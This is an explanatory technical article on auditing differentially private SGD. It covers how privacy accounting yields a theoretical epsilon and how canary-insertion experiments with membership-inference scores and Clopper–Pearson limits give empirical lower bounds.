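# Auditing DP-SGD by experiment: how inserting one record yields a lower bound on epsilon

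## What does epsilon promise about a training run, and why test it?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition that limits how much an algorithm's output can depend on any single record in a sensitive dataset. The output may be one statistic, such as the average bill in a hospital's admissions data, or all the parameters of a neural network. For neural networks, the usual way to meet the condition is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which caps each record's influence on training and adds random noise. The proof that DP-SGD is private yields a number called epsilon. The smaller epsilon is, the less the trained model can reveal about whether a given record was in the data.

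A privacy audit uses experiments to find a lower bound on epsilon. The auditor trains repeatedly with and without a chosen record, tries to tell from the results which runs included it, and calculates the bound from the success rate. What the audit can show about the proof depends on exactly what the proof claims.

### The definition

Take a dataset D and a second dataset D′ that differs from it by one extra or one missing record. Researchers call two such datasets neighbours. A randomized algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

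$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

The set S stands for anything an observer might check, such as whether the finished model has an unusually low error on a particular sentence. Ignoring δ, the presence of one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 2.7 when epsilon is 1, and by up to about 3,000 when epsilon is 8. If an outcome occurs in one of every 10,000 training runs without the record, then with the record it could occur in fewer than three of every 10,000 runs at an epsilon of 1, but in almost 30 percent of runs at an epsilon of 8. If it did occur that often, anyone who saw it would have good reason to think the record was in the training data.

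Epsilon also limits how accurately anyone can guess which of the two datasets was used for training. If a fair coin decides the dataset and δ is zero, nobody can guess correctly with probability above $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This limit is 73 percent at epsilon 1, 88 percent at epsilon 2 and 99.97 percent at epsilon 8, so the definition alone rules out very little at epsilon 8. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) gives the formula, although its introduction puts the figure for epsilon 2 at about 86 percent.

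The additive term δ allows for outcomes that exceed the ratio bound. In the worst case, an algorithm could expose each record outright with probability δ and still satisfy the definition. With n records, that means δn exposures on average, so *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) recommends a δ far below 1/n. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD does not expose whole records in this way. It satisfies the definition for infinitely many pairs of epsilon and δ, with a larger epsilon for each smaller δ, so an epsilon quoted without its δ means little.

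The strength of the guarantee at a given epsilon also depends on how neighbouring datasets differ and what counts as a record. Some work, including that of Jagielski and colleagues, replaces a record instead of adding or removing one. A sum of numbers between −1 and 1 changes by at most 1 when a number is removed, but by up to 2 when a −1 is replaced with a +1, so the same epsilon is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under replacement. *VaultGemma* (2025), by a team at Google, describes a language model with one billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start. Its records are sequences of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and Google DeepMind's page for the model, also called *VaultGemma*, gives an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. A person whose writing fills many sequences has a weaker guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a similar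 case, in which an epsilon of 2 per example becomes 40 for a user who contributed 20 examples.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a network by taking a small random batch of records, computing how the parameters should change to reduce the error on them, and adjusting the parameters slightly in that direction. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adapted an earlier private version of this procedure to neural networks. Each step of the adapted algorithm works as follows.

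For each of the N training records, the algorithm flips a biased coin that puts the record into the batch with probability q. This is Poisson sampling, and it makes the batch size vary around an average of L = qN. For every record x in the batch, the algorithm computes a separate gradient g(x), a vector with one entry per parameter. It then clips the gradient: if the vector is longer than a fixed norm C, the algorithm scales it down to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.3 stays as it is. The algorithm sums the clipped gradients and adds independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σC, to every entry of the sum. Finally it divides by L and moves the parameters θ against the result, at a learning rate η:

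$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\Big(\sum_{x \in \text{batch}} \mathrm{clip}_C\big(g(x)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big).$$

DP-SGD needs both clipping and noise to hide a record. Because no clipped gradient is longer than C, one extra record can shift the sum by at most C, while the noise along that direction has standard deviation σC. An observer who knew everything else about the step would have to distinguish two bell curves whose centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart, or a quarter of a standard deviation when σ = 4. Without noise, the observer could detect even a tiny shift, and an unclipped gradient could be large enough to stand out from the noise. Sampling also helps hide the record, because at q = 0.01 it is left out of about 99 in every 100 steps and the observer does not know which ones.

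The code often departs from this description. For efficiency, Abadi and colleagues shuffled the data and split it into groups, but their analysis assumed independent coin flips. Ponomareva and colleagues call the practice "common, though inaccurate", because the best guarantees proven so far for shuffling are weaker.

### From single steps to a theoretical epsilon

A single step reveals little, but training takes thousands of steps on the same data. A privacy accountant is a procedure that computes one epsilon for the whole run from the sampling probability, the noise level, the number of steps and a chosen δ. It relies on composition, the property that if several algorithms are each differentially private, their combined outputs are too, with larger parameters.

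How much epsilon grows over a training run depends heavily on the mathematics used to combine the steps. Abadi and colleagues considered a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, so each record enters about 100 batches. Slides on their work, *Deep Learning with differential privacy*, give an epsilon of 0.024 and a δ of 10⁻⁷ for one step. Simple addition over 10,000 steps would give an epsilon of 240, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. The strong composition theorem, a sharper result, lowers it to 9.34, and the accountant that Abadi and colleagues introduced lowers it to 1.26, both at a δ of 10⁻⁵.

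Adding up the epsilons of individual steps gives a loose bound because it assumes that every step produces its most revealing outcome. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the record and its probability without it. This loss is random because of the noise. Some steps look more like training with the record and others more like training without it, so much of the loss cancels over a long run. Abadi and colleagues' "moments accountant" accounts for this cancellation by tracking the distribution of the loss. For each step, it bounds the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda \cdot \text{loss}}$ for a range of values of λ. It then adds these bounds across steps and converts the total into a limit on the probability of a large overall loss, which gives a guarantee in terms of epsilon and δ. For suitable settings, the resulting epsilon grows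 like $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, where T is the number of steps, so training for four times as many steps roughly doubles it.

Later accountants track the full distribution of the loss, which tightens the bound on epsilon further. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a million records, batches of 5,000 and σ = 1. After one pass through the data, an older accountant gives an epsilon of 1.2 and a newer one gives 0.59. After 100 passes, they give 4.95 and 4.62. Both calculations cover the same training and the same resulting models, so the lower values come entirely from a better proof.

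Large epsilons remain normal even with the newer accounting. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning at epsilons of 8 and 16. An epsilon of 16 allows a probability ratio of almost nine million.

Building the proof step by step can also make the theoretical epsilon far too large for the finished model. The accountant totals what all the noised gradients reveal, so the guarantee holds against an adversary who sees every update. The finished model is computed from those updates, and anything computed from a private output is at least as private, so the same epsilon is valid for the model too. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversary Instantiation* that the assumption that the adversary sees every update was not chosen for its realism. For convex models, whose error surface has a single valley, mathematicians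 can analyse the final output directly under certain conditions, but Nasr and colleagues knew of no such technique for deep networks in general. The proof also allows the adversary to set gradients directly, and it covers every possible dataset, however contrived.

### Proof from above, attack from below

The definition applies to every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs, so a proof has to cover all of them. Where the prover cannot analyse the algorithm exactly, they must err on the side of a larger epsilon. An attacker needs only one pair of neighbouring datasets, and one outcome that helps tell them apart, to show that epsilon cannot be below a certain value.

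Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, write the quantity in the middle as a formula. At a given δ, the true epsilon of an algorithm is

$$\varepsilon^{*}(\delta) = \log \sup_{D, D'} \sup_{S} \frac{\Pr[A(D) \in S] - \delta}{\Pr[A(D') \in S]},$$

where "sup" means the largest value over all neighbours and all sets of outputs, or the limit that the values approach. An auditor picks one D, one D′ and one S, and so obtains something no larger than this. The accountant obtains something no smaller. If the proof, the code and the statistics are all sound,

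$$\text{empirical epsilon} \;\le\; \text{true epsilon} \;\le\; \text{theoretical epsilon}.$$

Suppose the privacy accounting for a training run gives an epsilon of 8 at a δ of 10⁻⁵. An auditor then finds an outcome that occurs in 60 percent of runs with the chosen record and 5 percent of runs without it. The ratio is 12 and its natural logarithm is about 2.5, so if those percentages are exact, the true epsilon is between 2.5 and 8. Better accounting could lower the upper bound, and a better attack could raise the lower one. If the auditor finds no such outcome, the lower bound is zero, either because privacy is excellent or because the attack is poor. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that finding the tightest epsilon of an arbitrary algorithm is intractable, so there is no general way to close the gap between the bounds.

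The attack is a form of membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, such as whether a certain patient was in a set of cancer cases. An auditor running this attack has unusual advantages, because they may choose the record and may know all the other training data.

### What an audit is for

One reason to test epsilon is to see how loose the proof is. People who train private models have a strong motive to hope that it is very loose. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Modi and colleagues cite a best accuracy of 60 percent at a theoretical epsilon near 1. Getting above 80 percent took an epsilon near 8, while models without privacy exceed 99 percent. If the true epsilon of the more accurate private model were 1, the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy would mostly disappear. Better accounting had already cut the provable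 epsilon of DP-SGD by factors of more than 1,000 compared with naive analysis, which encouraged this hope. But Jagielski and colleagues' first audits came within roughly a factor of ten of the theoretical value, which ruled out another gain on that scale.

Audits can also find faulty code. The theoretical epsilon describes the algorithm, and a program that clips the wrong quantity or adds too little noise may still train well. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes et al., 2023) describes such mistakes as common and hard to detect. Tools that check source code automatically help only partly, because they assume the basic noise-adding routines are correct and struggle with anything as complicated as DP-SGD, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle et al., 2025). An audit runs the actual program.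 If the empirical epsilon exceeds the theoretical one, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the code or the proof contains an error. Google's JAX-Privacy library now includes auditing tools alongside those for clipping, noise and accounting (Google Research, *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*).

The remaining use is to estimate leakage under a realistic adversary, such as one who can query the finished model but never saw the training. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest that a theoretical epsilon of up to 10 might be acceptable for a model that only serves predictions, if the strongest known audit gives an estimate ten times lower. This is the most practical use but also the most fragile, because it relies on an attack's failure. They warn that a later attack could expose more, and they say audits should complement a proven guarantee, not replace it.

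Jagielski and colleagues compared audits to cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. Cryptanalysis informs the design of ciphers and the choice of key lengths, and it gives people some reason to trust a cipher that withstands it. But the best attack known today doesn't settle how strong a cipher is, because someone may find a better one. They likewise advised against trying to measure an algorithm's privacy definitively by experiment, calling it "hopeless to try to anticipate all future attacks."

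An audit's confidence level accounts for luck in a finite number of training runs, but not for how likely somebody is to think of a better attack. Annamalai and colleagues therefore seem to claim too much when they write that, if an audit fails to refute a guarantee, programmers and clients can be assured, at some level of confidence, that the implementation satisfies it.

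## How is the distinguishing game played, trial by trial?

An auditor turns the definition of differential privacy into a guessing game and plays it many times. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr and colleagues divide the game among three roles. A crafter chooses the dataset D and the canary, the record whose presence the auditor will try to detect. A trainer secretly flips a coin to decide whether to train on D or on D plus the canary. A distinguisher examines what the training produced and guesses which dataset the trainer used.

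One auditor normally plays all three roles, so the point of separating them is to specify what information each one has. The crafter may pick any D and any canary, however contrived, because the guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. The trainer runs the code under test. The distinguisher knows both candidate datasets and receives the training output, which may be only the finished model or include every intermediate one, but it does not see the coin flip, the noise or the make-up of each batch.

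```
choose dataset D and canary x                      (crafter)
choose score function s and threshold t

repeat n times:
    b = fair coin flip, 0 or 1                     (trainer)
    if b = 0: output = train(D)                    fresh noise and batches
    if b = 1: output = train(D + x)                fresh noise and batches
    if s(output, D, x) > t: guess "present"        (distinguisher)
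    else:                   guess "absent"
    record b and the guess

false positive rate = share of b = 0 trials with guess "present"
false negative rate = share of b = 1 trials with guess "absent"
```

An audit can skip the coin flip. In *Tight Auditing*, Nasr and colleagues train T models on D and another T on D plus the canary. Each error rate depends on runs of only one kind, so the main effect of skipping the flip is to make the two groups equal in size.

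Auditors keep two error rates instead of a single accuracy figure because a distinguisher that is barely better than a coin can still be informative. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 images, at a theoretical epsilon of 4, the distinguisher in Nasr and colleagues' 2021 work guessed "present" in 1.7 percent of runs with the canary and 0.2 percent of runs without it. Its accuracy was below 51 percent. But the guess "present" was more than eight times as common when the canary was there, and that ratio is what epsilon limits. (How large an epsilon such counts can support is a separate, statistical matter.)

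### Reducing a model to one number

A trained network may have millions of parameters, so the distinguisher first reduces the output to a score. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes the adversary in an audit as a ranking function, which produces the score, and a rejection rule, which turns the score into a guess.

The simplest score is the model's loss on the canary, which is −ln p if the model gives the canary's correct label probability p. Training on an example usually lowers its loss, so a low loss suggests that the canary was present. Auditors reverse the sign so that a high score means "present". When intermediate models were available, Nasr and colleagues used either the average or the largest loss over all the steps. The largest loss worked better at theoretical epsilons up to 2, and the average did above that.

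The logit, ln(p/(1−p)), puts the same information on another scale. As p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the loss falls from 0.010 to 0.001, while the logit rises from 4.6 to 6.9. For a single canary, using the logit instead of the loss changes no guesses, because every cut-off on the loss has an equivalent cut-off on the logit. The logit is useful when the auditor wants to model the scores statistically, because losses on well-learned examples cluster near zero, while logits tend to spread out in something closer to a bell curve.

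A likelihood-ratio score uses that shape. Before the game starts, the auditor trains extra models with and without the canary and fits a bell curve to each group's logits. The score in a trial is the logarithm of how much more probable the observed logit is under the "with" curve than under the "without" curve. Suppose the logits average 3 with the canary and 2 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A logit of 3.2 is then about twice as probable with the canary, and the score is 0.7. Here the score rises steadily with the logit, so the extra models only help the auditor choose a sensible threshold. They matter more if the two standard deviations differ, or if the auditor pools many targets that each need their own baseline. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) uses LiRA against image classifiers, an attack that combines extra models with a statistical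 test in this way.

If the auditor knew both distributions exactly, no test could achieve a lower false negative rate than the likelihood ratio test at the same false positive rate. This result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is why so many attacks try to approximate the likelihood ratio. In practice, the auditor has to estimate the distributions, and a ratio computed from one logit uses no other information from the model.

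A distinguisher who can see the updates has a more direct option. Let c be the canary's clipped gradient, with length C, and let G be the noised sum of gradients from one training step. The dot product of c and G measures how far the sum points in the canary's direction. Dividing it by C² gives

$$\frac{\langle c, G\rangle}{C^2} = b + \frac{1}{C^2}\sum_{x \in \text{batch}} \big\langle c,\ \mathrm{clip}_C(g(x))\big\rangle + \sigma\xi ,$$

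where b is 1 if the canary is in the batch and 0 if not, the sum runs over the other records, and ξ is a standard Gaussian. The middle term is the overlap between the canary's gradient and everyone else's. In *Tight Auditing*, Nasr and colleagues construct the canary gradient so that they can expect this overlap to be zero. The score then follows a bell curve centred on 1 with the canary and on 0 without it, with standard deviation σ in both cases. For a score u, the log-likelihood ratio of those two curves is (u − ½)/σ², which rises with u. So a cut-off on the dot product is already the best possible test of that step, and no extra models are necessary.

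### Why any score is allowed

An auditor can use any score, whether a loss, a dot product or something new, because the definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs. A given score function and threshold determine the set of outputs that lead to the guess "present". Under the definition, the probability of that guess with the canary is therefore at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ.

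This is immunity to post-processing, which is also why the epsilon proved for a model's updates applies to the finished model. It holds as long as later steps don't take more information from the data. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) write the score as a function of the full output, the dataset D and the canary. The score can use D because D is the same whichever way the coin fell. A bad score makes the two cases look more alike than they are and lowers the empirical epsilon, but it cannot reduce the true error rates beyond what the guarantee permits.

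The auditor can choose any score that doesn't use the trainer's secrets, such as the coin flip or the random seed behind the noise, because the privacy guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who knows them. A score can use a secret by accident. For example, if the training program logs the exact number of records, the log reveals whether the record was inserted in each trial, and the auditor has to decide whether the log is part of the output that the proof covers. The auditor also has to choose the threshold carefully, because choosing it from the same trials used to estimate the error rates can undermine the stated confidence.

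### The same dataset every time, or a new one

The loop above keeps D fixed, but much of the research on membership inference draws a new dataset for every trial. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, define several versions of the game that differ in what stays fixed. If the record is fixed and the dataset is redrawn each time, the game measures the leakage about that record averaged over possible datasets. If the dataset is fixed too, only the training is random, and the game measures the leakage about that record in that particular dataset. They note that this last version, with a worst-case record and dataset, closely resembles the definition of differential privacy.

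A lower bound on epsilon remains valid even if D varies. Let x be the canary and let S_D be the set of outputs that lead to the guess "present" when the dataset is D. The guarantee holds for each D separately, and the average over D inherits it because ε and δ are the same throughout:

$$\Pr[A(D \cup \{x\}) \in S_D] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D) \in S_D] + \delta \quad \text{for every } D,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_D \Pr[A(D \cup \{x\}) \in S_D] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_D \Pr[A(D) \in S_D] + \delta .$$

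If the averaged rates violate the second line, at least one dataset must violate the first. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version in which the datasets, the canary and the test may all be random, as long as the auditor draws them independently of the randomness inside the training algorithm.

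But averaging over datasets can hide most of the leakage. For example, the canary might stand out in one dataset out of ten, where the distinguisher guesses "present" in 60 percent of runs with the canary and 5 percent without it. Those rates gave an epsilon of about 2.5 in the earlier example. In the other nine datasets, the rate might be 5 percent with or without the canary. An auditor who redrew the dataset for each run would then see average rates of 10.5 percent with the canary and 5 percent without it, which give an epsilon of about 0.7.

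Guépin and colleagues measured how much this matters for ordinary models, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a random run with the record scores higher than a random run without it, so 0.5 is chance level. They counted a record as high-risk if its AUC exceeded 0.8 with the dataset fixed. For the synthetic data generator Synthpop, trained on 1,000 census records, 94 percent of the high-risk records fell below 0.8 when evaluated with fresh datasets. For an image classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the figure was 40 percent. They suspect it was lower because an outlier in one large sample is more likely to be an outlier in the next.

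These percentages make the gap look wider than it is, since a record at 0.81 in one evaluation and 0.79 in the other counts as missed. The typical difference in AUC was about 0.07 in both cases, but for Synthpop it exceeded 0.1 for 15 percent of records and reached 0.26. Guépin and colleagues conclude that resampling is the wrong way to assess the release of a particular model. That seems right for a release. The case for fixing the dataset is even stronger in an audit, because a fixed dataset is closer to what the definition of differential privacy covers and, if the auditor chooses it well, can only help.

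### What the distinguisher gains from knowing D

Fixing D helps most if the distinguisher also knows D, because they can then work out the typical value of the overlap term in the dot-product formula and subtract it. If the other records are unknown and change from trial to trial, the overlap varies unpredictably and acts as additional noise. Suppose a canary shifts the score by 1 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1. With D known, and ignoring variation between batches, the best possible accuracy is 69 percent. If unknown data contribute three times as much variance as the noise, the two bell curves are only half a standard deviation apart and the best possible accuracy falls to 60 percent.

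Guépin and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the whole training set except whether it contained the target. With the dataset fixed, the mean AUC rose from 0.601 to 0.792. The attack brought no such improvement when the datasets varied, as expected of an attack tailored to a single dataset.

Even when D is known and fixed, the other records add some noise to what the distinguisher sees, because DP-SGD draws random batches and the distinguisher does not know which records are in them. Nasr and colleagues call this "intrinsic noise". When they built a dataset whose gradients were zero at the start and kept the model's parameters from changing, their lower bound rose significantly.

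### Some targets are easier to detect than others

How much a record leaks depends on how unusual it is. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, calculated this leakage exactly for an algorithm that publishes the average of its records. In their game, the target stays fixed while the dataset changes. The trainer draws n records from a population, flips a coin and, if it lands heads, overwrites a randomly chosen record with the target z. The distinguisher knows the population's mean and variance but not the drawn records.

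They define a leakage score for the target,

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{(z_j - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where d is the number of columns, and μ_j and σ_j² are the population mean and variance of column j. The sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the target lies from the mean in units of each column's own standard deviation. Assuming independent columns, and letting n and d grow in proportion, Azize and Basu prove that the log-likelihood ratio approaches a bell curve with variance m, centred on m/2 if the target is present and −m/2 if it is absent. The best possible accuracy is therefore Φ(√m/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

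The experiments used 1,000 records with 5,000 binary columns, which gives a typical record a score of about 5. The formula gives an accuracy of 69 percent at a score of 1, 87 percent at 5, and nearly 99 percent at 20. Accuracy varies this much even though the same algorithm processes every record, so a modest result for an ordinary record is little evidence of how exposed an outlier is.

Adding Gaussian noise to the average increases each σ_j² in the formula, so the noise has the same effect as natural variation in the data. Publishing the average of a random fraction ρ of the records multiplies m by ρ. Even without noise, m is finite and the distinguisher still makes mistakes. Azize and Basu describe this as the inherent privacy of the average. This privacy is fragile because it depends entirely on the adversary's ignorance. Someone who knew both candidate datasets could compute their averages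 and see which one matched, so the exact average has no useful differential privacy guarantee.

The result also applies to DP-SGD when the updates are visible, since each step publishes a noisy average of clipped gradients. The likelihood ratio then becomes a dot product with a correction for how much gradients vary in each direction. If they vary equally in all directions, it reduces to the plain dot product. No comparable formula exists for a finished deep network, but experiments show a similar pattern. Nasr and colleagues found that when the canary was a random handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, the loss attack did not do significantly better than chance, which they attributed to how alike the digits are. Random examples from CIFAR-10 or from a set of shopping records, which are more varied, were easier to detect. An auditor can therefore design a canary that stands out.

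Azize and Basu's game and Guépin and colleagues' fixed-dataset evaluation both replace a record, whereas the loop above adds one. A given epsilon is a stronger guarantee under replacement than under adding or removing a record. An auditor who used a replacement game to test a claim about adding or removing records could therefore wrongly conclude that a correct program violates its guarantee.

### What counts as one trial

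The error rates can be taken at face value only if the trials are independent. Dorseuil and colleagues describe the standard arrangement, in which every model trains on the same D, with or without the same canary, using a different seed for the noise. The number of false positives among the runs without the canary and the number of false negatives among the runs with it then each follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The runs are independent even though D is fixed, because only the training is random. They are also independent if a fresh D is drawn independently for each run. Reusing a seed breaks independence, since a second run with the same data and randomness repeats the first.

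A full training run normally counts as one trial, however many numbers the auditor extracts from it. An auditor who tests single steps, however, can get many trials from one run. In *Tight Auditing*, Nasr and colleagues compute two noised sums at every step, one with the possibility of a canary and one without, and record a dot product for each. They continue training from the sum without the canary, so no trace of it carries over, and each step has fresh noise. Those observations concern the privacy of one step, so extending the result to the whole run requires a further argument about composition.

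Training is expensive enough to make shortcuts attractive. One set of experiments in Nasr and colleagues' 2021 work, with 1,000 trials per setting, took 3,000 GPU hours. An obvious economy is to insert K canaries into each model and make K guesses, but the guesses all depend on the same model. If an unlucky draw of noise disturbs that model, it may spoil many guesses at once. Suppose each guess is correct with probability p and any two guesses have correlation r. The variance of the share of correct guesses, rearranged from a formula in Pillutla and colleagues, is

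$$\frac{p(1-p)}{K}\,\big(1 + (K-1)\,r\big).$$

With 100 canaries and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is almost eleven times what it would be for independent guesses, so the 100 guesses give about as much information as nine independent ones. A binomial calculation with 100 trials would therefore make the confidence interval far too narrow. In simulations with randomly chosen canaries and simple Gaussian noise, Pillutla and colleagues found that the correlation shrank as the number of canaries or dimensions grew. An auditor still has to measure the correlation or use a method that remains valid when guesses are correlated.

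Testing several canaries on one model also changes which datasets the auditor compares. A dataset with K canaries and one with none differ by K records, so the guarantee weakens to Kε, with a larger δ, as it does for a user who contributed K examples. At an epsilon of 1, ten canaries raise the permitted ratio to about 22,000. Pillutla and colleagues point out that some earlier audits ignored this difference and assumed independent guesses without justification. They instead compare K canaries with K − 1, which keeps the datasets neighbours, and draw all the canaries at random from one distribution so that each model can be used for many tests. The other K − 1 canaries then vary from run to run and make the score slightly noisier, as an unknown D does.

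One-run audits train a single model and flip a separate coin for each canary. Dorseuil and colleagues explain that the scores are not independent even though the coin flips are, so the usual binomial intervals do not apply. The bound has to come from a theorem that holds however the scores are correlated.

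## How do error rates become a lower bound on epsilon?

The auditor runs independent trials and counts the false positives and false negatives. The algebra that converts these counts into an empirical epsilon is simple and exact, but the auditor must also allow for chance variation in the counts, which can remove most of the resulting epsilon.

### Two conditions on the errors

Let S be the set of outputs that lead to the guess "present". Its probability is the false positive rate (FPR) without the canary and 1 − FNR with it, where FNR is the false negative rate. The definition of differential privacy then gives

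$$1 - \text{FNR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta .$$

The definition also applies to the outputs outside S, and with the two datasets exchanged. The guess "absent" has probability 1 − FPR without the canary and FNR with it, so

$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FNR} + \delta .$$

Rearranging both lines gives the conditions on which most audits rest:

$$e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \text{FNR} \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \text{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FNR} \ge 1-\delta .$$

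Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) prove the converse in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*. If both conditions hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S, the algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private, so the error-rate conditions are equivalent to the definition. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr and colleagues cite this result but print both inequalities with the sign reversed. As printed, the conditions fail even for a distinguisher who flips a coin and is wrong half the time in each case. This looks like a misprint, since the formula they then use for epsilon is correct.

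That formula comes from solving each condition for epsilon and keeping the larger answer:

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ 0\right\}.$$

In the earlier example, the distinguisher guessed "present" in 60 percent of runs with the canary and 5 percent without it. Dividing by the false positive rate gave ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5, while dividing by the false negative rate gives ln(0.95/0.40), or about 0.9. For any distinguisher that beats chance, dividing by the smaller error rate gives the larger value. Jagielski and colleagues give an example in which the false negative rate is smaller. The probability of "present" is 80 percent with the canary and 40 percent without it, so the ratio is 2 for "present" but 60 to 20, or 3, for "absent". An auditor can compute both ratios from the same trials.

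The two conditions can be plotted on a square with the false positive rate along the bottom and the false negative rate up the side. A perfect distinguisher is at the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero. Anyone who guesses without looking at the output is on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the rates add up to 1. The conditions are two straight lines that cut off the bottom left corner. One drops steeply from just below the top left corner, and the other slopes gently down to just short of the bottom right corner. They cross where both error rates equal (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). This is 27 percent at an epsilon of 1, 1.8 percent at 4 and 0.03 percent at 8, so the region they cut off shrinks as epsilon grows.

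Kairouz and colleagues call the permitted area the privacy region. It has a mirror image above the diagonal for distinguishers that are wrong more often than random guessing, and reversing their guesses would move them below the diagonal. An auditor who knew both error rates exactly would plot them as a point in the square and report the smallest epsilon whose region contains it.

### From counts to upper limits

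The auditor doesn't know the error rates exactly. Suppose the auditor guesses "present" in 5 of 100 runs without the canary and 60 of 100 runs with it. The formula gives 2.5 again, but a true false positive rate of 10 percent could also produce five false positives in 100 runs, and that rate would halve the ratio in the formula. Higher error rates always lower the epsilon that the formula gives, so a safe bound needs an upper limit on each error rate.

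The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson limit. For k errors in n independent trials, it is the error rate p at which a count of k or fewer would have some small, chosen probability. If the whole audit may fail with probability γ, each limit uses γ/2, and p solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i} = \frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

For five errors in 100 trials and γ = 0.05, the answer is 11.3 percent, because at that true rate an auditor would see five or fewer errors only 2.5 percent of the time. Software finds p as a quantile of the beta distribution, so the entire conversion takes a few lines:

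```
# fp errors in n0 runs without the canary, fn errors in n1 runs with it
fpr_hi = beta.ppf(1 - gamma/2, fp + 1, n0 - fp)
fnr_hi = beta.ppf(1 - gamma/2, fn + 1, n1 - fn)
eps = max(log((1 - delta - fnr_hi) / fpr_hi),
          log((1 - delta - fpr_hi) / fnr_hi), 0)
```

In the example, the upper limit on the false negative rate is 50.3 percent, and the bound falls from 2.5 to 1.48. (If an upper limit is so high that a numerator is zero or negative, that half of the formula gives no bound.)

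The auditor gives each error rate's limit half of the permitted failure probability because the bound can be wrong if either limit is wrong. The chance that at least one limit fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so if each fails at most 2.5 percent of the time, the bound fails at most 5 percent of the time. An uneven split would be equally valid if the auditor fixed it in advance. The 5 percent maximum still holds when the auditor takes the larger of the two logarithms, since both use the same pair of limits.

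It is easy to set the confidence limits slightly too cautiously. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audits a system that generates synthetic data, using the same formula written in terms of correct guesses. It divides each canary's failure probability among four limits: lower limits on the two rates of correct guesses and upper limits on the two error rates. But a lower limit on the true positive rate is 1 minus the upper limit on the false negative rate, so only two of the four limits are distinct, and dividing by two would have been enough. A more common source of confusion is that statistical packages report two-sided intervals. The upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval already has a failure probability of 2.5 percent, which is what a 95 percent audit needs for each limit.

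Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, compares the Clopper–Pearson interval, which always covers the true rate at least as often as promised, with approximations that may fall short for some rates. The exact interval is wider than the best-known approximations by about 1/n, where n is the number of trials. With 1,000 trials the difference is about 0.1 percentage points, which matters little for an error rate of 16 percent but is large for one of 0.2 percent. The exact interval still seems the better choice for an audit, because a bound that is too high could lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that an implementation violates its privacy guarantee. The approximation taught in most introductory courses, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is unsuitable because it has zero width when no errors are observed,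 and the auditor would then report an infinite epsilon.

Clopper–Pearson limits are popular in the audits that Annamalai and colleagues reviewed, but some audits reported no confidence level. The epsilon values from those audits are estimates of what the attack achieved and may well exceed the true epsilon.

### What "95 percent confidence" covers

Dorseuil and colleagues define the confidence level as a property of the procedure. The true epsilon is a fixed, unknown number, and the bound varies because the trials are random. If many auditors independently repeated the whole audit at 95 percent confidence, at least 95 percent of them would report a bound no higher than the true epsilon. Any single bound is either right or wrong, so Jagielski and colleagues are speaking loosely when they say of one result that the true epsilon is at least 4.54 "with 99% probability".

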